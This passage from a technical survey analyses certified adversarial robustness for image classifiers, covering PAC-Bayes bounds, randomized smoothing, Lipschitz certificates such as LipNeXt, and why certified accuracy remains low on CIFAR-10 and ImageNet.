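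### FGM and PGM with spectral norms

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) derives bounds that carry robustness from training data to new data for specific gradient attacks, such as the fast gradient method (FGM) and the projected gradient method (PGM). FGM is the general form of FGSM. With an ℓ2 budget, it moves the input a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. PGM is the corresponding form of PGD and takes r steps of size α.

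The proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights and asks how far the noise can change the scores on attacked inputs. The answer depends on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any input. Let Π be the product of these norms over all layers, and let T be the sum, over layers, of the product of the norms up to that layer. For a network with k layers of h units, the bound on the gap is of order

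( (B + ε) · k / γ ) · Π · (1 + εΠT/κ) · √( h · ln(kh) · F / m ),

apart from a logarithmic term. Here B is the greatest length of an input, and F adds up each layer's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. On the training data, an attacked input counts as an error unless the true class leads by more than the margin γ. The constant κ is the smallest allowed length of the loss gradient at any input within the budget.

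The theorem includes κ because FGM scales every gradient to length ε. If the original gradient is almost zero, a tiny change to the weights can reverse the perturbation. Suppose a network has five layers, each with spectral norm 1, and ε is 2.44. Then Π = 1 and T = 5. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gradient cannot be longer than 1, so κ is at most 1 and the factor 1 + εΠT/κ is at least 13.2. If κ is 0.1, the factor is 123. Confident predictions have gradients near zero, so the bound would also be very loose for a network whose large scores mask its gradients.

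For PGM the result depends on q = 2αΠT/κ. The extra steps contribute the factor 1 + q + q² + … + q^(r−1). In the same network with κ = 1, a step size of 0.05 gives q = 0.5, and this factor stays below 2 for any number of steps. A step size of 0.2 gives q = 2, and the factor reaches 1,023 at ten steps.

The formula leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no percentage for a real network. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In practice, it is useful as a reason to keep the spectral norms small. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of ℓ2 length 2.44, Farnia and colleagues found that doing so raised test accuracy by 9 points under FGM and 11 points under PGM. They leave the Carlini-Wagner attack to future work.

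Later proofs do not need the gradient condition. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, reports that the FGM term made the earlier bound much looser and restates an improved version. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* obtains a bound that matches the one for ordinary generalization and needs no additional assumptions. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach to networks that classify graphs and identifies the key step as controlling how the robust margin changes with the weights.

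The robust margin is the true class's smallest lead over the other classes anywhere within the perturbation budget. If changing the weights alters the lead by at most t at every point, the smallest lead also changes by at most t, so the proof does not need to track how the worst-case attack changes with the weights. The resulting bound covers every attack within the budget, but applying it requires the robust margin of each training input, the same computationally demanding minimum that certificates are designed to bound.

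The paper on spectrally normalized bounds removes the extra terms in older bounds, which shows that they were unnecessary. It concludes that the terms came only from how the older bounds were derived and do not contribute to poor robust generalization. But the robust and ordinary generalization gaps can differ even when their upper bounds have the same form, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

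Earlier Rademacher complexity bounds for networks under attack grew with depth, width and the diameter of the data. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) limits the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity with a bound that doesn't depend on any of the three. The paper's separate worst-case generalization bound shrinks only as m^(−1/d), where m is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, that factor is 0.996.

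### Averaging over perturbations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the maximum by drawing perturbations at random. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier is wrong after one perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of n such draws causes an error. Hence

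averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ adversarial risk.

The classifier is a weighted vote among many models, with weights given by Q. The theorem applies the PAC-Bayes formula above to the models' average error on perturbed inputs. The number of perturbations per image does not appear in the theorem, because altered copies of one digit cannot replace different digits. When the vote is wrong, models holding at least half of the weight are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the models' average error.

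In the main experiment, the voters were decision trees that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. About 7,000 images served to train the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to choose Q and compute the bound. To perturb an image, the researchers ran PGD against the prior's vote and added small uniform noise. These are the results for trees that output only +1 or −1:

| Defense during training | Measured averaged risk | Bound on averaged risk | Error under ordinary PGD |
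|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| Uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| Iterated FGSM with noise | 3.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| PGD with noise | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The last two bounds are informative, but the first is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing between two classes. Much of the slack comes from the factor of 2, since half of 57.7% is 28.9%, which is close to the measured risk.

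The averaged-max bounds were looser. With the PGD defense, the bound was 14.3% for trees that output only +1 or −1, but 138.9% for trees that output any value in between. One version of the theorem adds a total variation term that is small only when the same perturbation fools most voters, and this term made the bound vacuous for the second kind of tree.

The averaged risk can be much lower than the adversarial risk. In the two-Gaussian example, random shifts of ±0.1 give an averaged risk of 2.3%. Taking the worst of 100 random shifts raises the risk only to about 4.0%, against an adversarial risk of 15.9%. A random shift would match FGSM only if all 100 of its signs were right, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Viallard and colleagues' perturbations are far more damaging than random shifts because they start from PGD.

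They conclude that their bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the classical adversarial risk. For this they have an inequality:

adversarial risk ≤ averaged risk + total variation distance.

In the experiment, the distance between the distributions of worst-case inputs and randomly perturbed inputs is essentially 1, because each digital image has one chosen worst-case perturbation and continuous noise has zero probability of producing exactly that point. This makes the inequality vacuous. In the table, the error under ordinary PGD is below every bound, but PGD may miss adversarial examples. With no defense, PGD caused fewer errors than the random perturbations did, so it probably missed some here, although the added noise may also have pushed a few perturbations slightly over the budget.

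### Smoothing the inputs and the weights

Randomized smoothing can replace the average over perturbations with a guarantee for every perturbation within the budget. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) combine it with PAC-Bayes in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, because certificates for single inputs do not cover unseen data. They obtain non-vacuous bounds under ℓ2 attacks for stochastic convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

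In a simple version of the idea, PAC-Bayes first bounds the error rate on noisy inputs, which requires no attack. With a 5% training error under noise and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, the sharper bound for 50,000 examples is again 10.6%. By the Neyman-Pearson argument, an attack of ℓ2 length r can then raise an error rate of q under noise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). This function is concave, so the bound also holds for the average over inputs. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a classifier that adds fresh noise to each input and returns one prediction has an error of at most 22.7% on new data under every attack within the budget.

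Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add Gaussian noise to both the inputs and the weights and take a majority vote. If the top class has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, they certify the prediction within an ℓ2 radius of

σ · √( −2 · ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² ) ).

For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.505, the same as the exact KL certificate. The Neyman-Pearson formula gives 0.64 from the same votes, and it remains valid when the weights are random too.

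The main theorem states that, with high probability over the training set, the vote's error on new data is at most its margin loss on the training data plus a complexity term. The bound covers all perturbations within each input's own certified radius, but the prediction cannot change within that radius, so this error equals the vote's clean error. A new input with an almost tied vote has a radius near zero and can still count as a success. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on certified accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget.

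The theorem also permits only very small noise, because its proof requires that the noise hardly change any score. For a network with three layers of 784 units, spectral norms of 1, a margin of 1 and inputs of length up to 10, the largest permitted σ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. This limits the radius for a 90% vote to about the same size. The KL divergence from the zero-centered prior is at least 6.8 × 10¹¹ nats, so the bound is vacuous for any realistic dataset.

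The experiments used much larger noise, chosen to reduce accuracy by about 2% on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorem depends on the spectral norms, so the researchers added a training penalty that reduces them by making the rows of the network's combined weight matrix less similar. Certified radii increased modestly on all four datasets with little change in accuracy, and training took at most 3.3% longer. The researchers computed these radii by certifying test images one at a time, and they warn that the results are not comparable with those for ordinary smoothed classifiers.

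### A failure rate for new inputs

None of these generalization bounds certifies an individual input, because each limits an average over inputs. A bound of 6.5% on the averaged risk allows an average of 130 failures per 2,000 new digits and does not identify which digits will fail. The mutual-information bound also averages over training sets, and ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds also average over models drawn from Q. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive PAC-Bayes bounds for a single model drawn from Q, but these still average over inputs.

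The bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A certificate does not require this assumption, but it must be computed separately for each input. It proves only that the prediction is stable, so the certified label can still be wrong.

When labeled data can be set aside, testing on it usually gives a tighter bound on the failure rate than PAC-Bayes does. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the error measured on 10,000 held-out images at 95% confidence, compared with 10.1 points for PAC-Bayes with 50,000 training images and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats. If every image without a certificate counts as an error, the test gives a lower bound on robust accuracy on new data against any attack within the budget.

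## Why certified accuracy remains low

Certifying held-out images one at a time gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and that bound is still low except at small budgets. The best deterministic ℓ2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose networks have up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network trained with extra generated images correctly classifies 92.7% of clean test images and certifies 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255 and, with a separately trained network, 22.4% at a budget of 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues still used LipNeXt as their deterministic reference in November 2026.

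On CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues have the best deterministic certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, about 65%. At 8/255 their method certifies 35.8%, less than the 40.4% of SortNet, an older network with a specialized Lipschitz design. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their method certifies 28.2% at a budget of only 1/255.

Randomized smoothing does better at several of these budgets:

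| Data and norm | Budget | Best deterministic result | Smoothing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 36/255 | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 72/255 | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 108/255 | 55.8% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 36/255 | 41.2% | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1 | 22.4% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 40.4% | – |

Most of the smoothing figures are for larger radii than the budgets beside them, but they still apply because a certificate for a large radius also covers smaller ones. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* reports the CIFAR-10 figures, measured on 512 images at radii of 0.25 and 0.5. The 71% is for ImageNet at radius 0.5 and comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying.

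The 39.6% is for an ensemble and comes from a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists 50.1% on ImageNet at radius 1 for UCAN, a method that adds unequal amounts of noise to different pixels. With unequal noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so the 50.1% belongs in the table only if the radius is the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

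### A margin divided by a sensitivity

LipNeXt relies on a Lipschitz certificate. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A change of ℓ2 length r therefore moves the vector of class scores by at most L·r. The margin M is the top score's lead over the runner-up. Because it is a difference between two scores, it can shrink by at most √2·L·r, and the prediction cannot change while

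r < M / (√2·L).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the version for other norms and stress that computing the certificate takes one pass through the network. The two-Gaussian example has a single score, the sum s, so the √2 drops out. An input change of length r moves the sum by at most 10r. At a class center, where s is 20, the certified radius is 2, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

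This proof uses no entropy, mutual information or divergence, so the leading deterministic results do not come from an information measure. Smoothing can be analyzed with either kind of argument. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the top-class probability under noise, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base network. Dividing a margin by that constant gives the Neyman-Pearson radius again.

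The Lipschitz constant L of an ordinary network is unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but it is often too loose to be useful. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances by a factor of 10 and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so L is 1. The product of their constants is 100, which makes the certified radius a hundred times too small.

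LipNeXt avoids most of this slack by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign, so they mix information between neighboring positions by shifting some channels. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by this method at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

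### Dividing the loss

An image doesn't count toward certified accuracy if the classifier gets it wrong without any attack, or gets it right but has no certificate at the given perturbation budget. The table shows how many percentage points are lost for each reason. In the smoothing rows, σ = 0.5 and abstentions count as clean errors.

| Classifier | Budget | Total loss | Clean errors | Correct but uncertified |
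|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 44.2 | 7.3 | 36.9 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 58.8 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 18.6 |
| Melis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 34.9 | 20.8 | 14.1 |
| Melis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 64.2 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| Standard smoothing, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 11.6 |
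| Standard smoothing, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1 | 78.2 | 36.6 | 41.6 |

At small radii, the evidence suggests that certified accuracy is low mainly because of limited capacity in constrained networks and noise in smoothed ones. At large radii, insufficient margins matter more, and on CIFAR-10 more data helps with this problem far more than a larger network does. Overlap between classes probably contributes little at small radii, and its contribution at large radii is unknown.

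The transport limits for CIFAR-10 training images are 100% at every CIFAR-10 budget in the table, but they apply only to that sample. Certified accuracy on new images is better evidence about the population. If a classifier certifies 82.2% of new images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, overlap can force errors on at most about 18% of images at that budget, apart from sampling error. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 40.4%, so by the same reasoning overlap could force errors on up to about 60% of images.

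An indirect estimate for 8/255 is much smaller. Brau and colleagues cite a study that fitted a curve to attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that it levels off near 90%. The study's best network reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images. Closing the gap would take on the order of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the existing network. The 90% figure is extrapolated from accuracy under attack, so it cannot prove that 90% robust accuracy is possible.

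### Looseness that appears as clean error

Loose certificates only slightly lower the certified accuracy of networks trained to be certifiable. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, Melis and colleagues' network had 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.1% certified accuracy. Its robust accuracy lies between these figures, so the looseness of the certificate lowers certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points. At 8/255, looseness lowers it by less than one point, while actual adversarial examples lower it by at least 17.

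Melis and colleagues started from a teacher network with the same seven-layer design, trained only to withstand attacks. At 2/255 it kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the same verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Certified training makes the proofs succeed but lowers accuracy. The certifiable network's clean accuracy was 9.5 points below the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. Much of the effect of a loose certificate is therefore higher clean error.

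Even so, the need for a proof explains only part of the gap between the best certified and attacked accuracies. At 8/255, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.0%, only six points above the certifiable network's 35.8%. The network in the scaling study reached 74%, another 32 points higher, but it was far larger than the seven-layer teacher and was trained on hundreds of millions of images. Certified training contributes to this difference too, because verifiers of this kind are hard to apply to large networks, which limits capacity.

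The certified radius of a smoothed classifier is exact for the worst-case base classifier but can be smaller than the true robust radius for a real one. This may be why Cohen and colleagues' attack often failed well outside the certified radius.

### Capacity and data

A Lipschitz constraint need not reduce accuracy. If inputs of two classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can use the score F(x), defined as half the distance from x to the nearest input of class −1 minus half the distance to the nearest input of class +1. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it is above ε at every input of class +1 and below −ε at every input of class −1, so each prediction gets a certified radius of at least ε. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitably designed constrained networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the case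 of several outputs is open.

In practice, constrained networks seem to need many more weights than ordinary ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 by smoothing a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at nearly the same radius with two billion weights. Unlike LipNeXt's guarantee, the smoothing guarantee holds only with high probability, but that difference is far too small to explain the 15-point gap.

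Enlarging LipNeXt still helps on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% by quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network. This multiplies the number of weights by about 16, so each doubling in size added about 1.8 points. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

CIFAR-10 is different. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, when Hu and colleagues enlarged the network or added generated training images:

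| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 million weights, original data | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Generated images added, 256 million weights | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| 256 to 512 million weights, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Extra data helps more as the radius grows, while extra capacity helps most on clean images. With only the original data, the larger network did worse than the smaller one at the largest radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. A shortage of data is therefore one cause of low certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report an estimate from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. If that trend continued, raising certified accuracy from 55.8% to 95% would take about eight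 doublings, or about 250 times as much data.

Training can also trade accuracy at one radius for accuracy at another. AOL, an earlier Lipschitz network, certifies 49.0% of images at radius 108/255 without extra data, while the 256-million-weight LipNeXt certifies 43.3%. But AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%. Brau and colleagues describe the training losses for these networks as ways to divide a fixed amount of margin among images.

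### Accuracy lost to noise

A smoothed classifier has to recognize noisy images, which lowers its accuracy even without an attack. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the certified accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 was 63.4% at radius zero, 51.8% at 0.25 and 21.8% at 1. About three quarters of the shortfall from 100% at radius 0.25 was therefore already present at radius zero. When the network was trained without noise, its certified accuracy at radius zero was only 8.4%.

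Less noise would preserve more detail, but the same vote would then certify a proportionally smaller radius. This is why Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier for a budget of 3 had much lower clean accuracy than their classifier for 0.5.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report stable predictions separately from correct ones, which helps to locate the damage. They smoothed a large vision transformer on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, using a diffusion model to remove noise first:

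| ℓ2 radius | Certified stable | Certified stable and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 59.4% |
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% |

At radius zero, the classifier had a clear majority for the wrong label on 32% of the images. A tighter certificate would only prove that those wrong answers are stable. Certified accuracy was already 41 points below 100% at radius zero, and it fell only another 11 points by radius 0.75.

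### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball in the ℓ2 norm, but perturbation budgets for images are usually set in ℓ∞. For inputs with d coordinates, an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that such conversions have given state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ℓ∞, which fits the results at 2/255.

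Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, so larger ℓ∞ budgets are hard to certify. With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the ℓ2 radius is 1.16. On CIFAR-10, √d is √3072, or 55.4, which gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of about 5.3/255. On a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet input with three color channels, √d is 388 and the guarantee is about 0.76/255. This is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers no change to a stored 8-bit image.

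To certify 8/255 with the same 99% vote, σ would have to be 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. In three papers from 2020, researchers studied whether non-Gaussian noise could avoid this.

Yang, Duan and colleagues prove in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that certificates using only the label frequencies under noise cannot give useful accuracy against ℓp changes much larger than min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)), up to a constant, when the input dimension d is high. This limit is of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ but does not shrink with d for ℓ2. The proof assumes that distant inputs remain distinguishable under the noise, since otherwise no classifier could be accurate.

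In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues derive a lower bound on the additive noise needed to protect every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε. For a fixed lead of the top class over the runner-up, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least order √d·ε in 99% of the pixels, where d is the dimension of the image. They conclude that as images get larger, the noise will eventually obscure their content.

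In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues study noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same distribution. For a broad class of such distributions, they prove that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. Gaussian noise achieves the same rate, so changing the shape of the noise within this class can improve the radius by at most a constant factor.

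These results explain why smoothing performs poorly at large ℓ∞ budgets, but not why certified ℓ2 accuracy is low. They also do not rule out certificates that use more information about the base classifier than its label frequencies, and they do not apply to deterministic methods such as SortNet.

More pixels do not always make the problem worse, because neighboring pixels often repeat the same information. If we replace every pixel of an image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, a classifier that averages each block halves the noise, so it can tolerate twice the σ with no loss of accuracy. The ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues also observe that larger images tolerate more noise. The noise that Blum, Dick and colleagues show is necessary destroys accuracy only to the extent that the added pixels carry new detail that the classifier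 needs.

### The largest radius that sampling can prove

The smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p) has no upper limit as p approaches 1, but a finite sample can never prove that p is 1. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower confidence bound on p with failure probability a is

p ≥ a^(1/n).

This is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, the standard confidence bound for a proportion. For n = 100,000 and a = 0.001, the bound is 0.999931 and the radius is 3.81σ. With σ = 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91, however stable the classifier is. The cap rises very slowly with the number of copies:

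| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 24 million | 5.00σ |

Below the cap, sampling lowers certified accuracy only slightly if the number of noisy copies is large. For σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, the top class needs a true share of at least 97.7%. Proving this with 100,000 copies requires a share of about 97.9% in the sample, so only images whose true share lies between those two values are likely to lose their certificate. With 1,000 copies, the required sample share rises to 99.1%, and many more images lose their certificate.

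Because the certified radius is capped at a given noise level, larger perturbation budgets require more noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 3 requires σ of at least 0.79, even if the vote is unanimous. The accuracy lost to the added noise then appears as clean error, although the sample size is partly responsible.

### Cheaper certificates and weaker guarantees

Sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, based on Cohen and colleagues' figure of about 110 seconds per image. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image on a newer processor with a different network, and 691 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 network on a Raspberry Pi. As Hu and colleagues note, most smoothing studies therefore test at most 1,000 images, which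 leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

Some methods speed up certification without weakening the guarantee. One from 2024 stops sampling as soon as a statistically valid bound is good enough. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut the time per image on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, and its certified accuracies were within 0.6 points of those of standard smoothing. Three faster proposals from 2026 give weaker guarantees.

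Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a quick test that limits false approvals only on average over inputs. On ImageNet at radius 0.14 with a ResNet-50, 48.5% of all images were approved and correctly labeled, whereas full smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.1%. The quick test reduced the number of passes from 2,000 to 51, including 50 to choose the label. At radius 0.5, the corresponding percentages were 28.0% and 47.6%.

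A second version runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. At radius 0.14, it took 829 passes and approved 72.4% of images, whereas full smoothing certified 70.1%. The extra 2.3 points come from images approved without a valid certificate, so this version also has the weaker guarantee.

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They subtract a safety offset, chosen on separate images so that the reduced share is a valid lower bound for a stated fraction of inputs on average. On CIFAR-10 they certify a positive radius for 70.3% of images with correct labels, against 70.9% for sampling, using one pass per image instead of 10,000. Including preparation, the method saves computation after about 50,000 images.

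The main comparison uses a confidence of only 75% for both sampling and the surrogate, so on average up to 25% of the surrogate's radii may be too large. If all the invalid radii fell on images that count as certified, only 45.3% would remain certified. Park and colleagues also test higher confidence levels, up to 99%.

The theorem leaves another gap when the input has already been attacked. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier keeps its label around a clean input, but the deployed system returns the label of the surrogate, an ordinary network that an attacker can target directly. An attacked image is also no longer a typical draw from the distribution used to choose the offset.

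Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on noisy inputs by treating it as approximately linear near the original input. This gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores, which they convert into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from it and put the top class's share of wins into the smoothing formula. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual behavior under noise.

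Their own comparison suggests that this difference is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, they report 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 with their method and 0.0% with direct sampling. That radius requires the smoothed network to give the right label to at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies. If it did so for three quarters of the images, 100,000 direct samples would have confirmed it for most of them. The theoretical analysis assumes that the variance of the scores is small and leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not make the certificate valid, and the 75.2% is not a certified accuracy in the sense used here.

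### Rounding errors

Lipschitz certificates need no sampling, but their proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that itself computes exactly. The proofs are correct for the ideal network, but the deployed network rounds its results. An attacker who controls the weights can exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation sizes.

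Murray addresses this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region the certificate covers. If rounding changes each score by at most e anywhere in that region, a computed margin above √2·L·r + 4e is enough to certify radius r. The 4e is needed because rounding can change the margin by up to 2e at the original input and another 2e at the attacked one.

Errors in estimating L can be more serious. A common method for finding a layer's largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below. If it stops 1% short in each of 32 layers, the estimated constant is 0.99³² ≈ 0.72 times the true bound, and every certified radius is 38% too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier certifier, that let a network appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although it had many adversarial examples within that budget.

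LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, approximates its updates, and restores exact orthogonality only at the end of each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues note that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final check.
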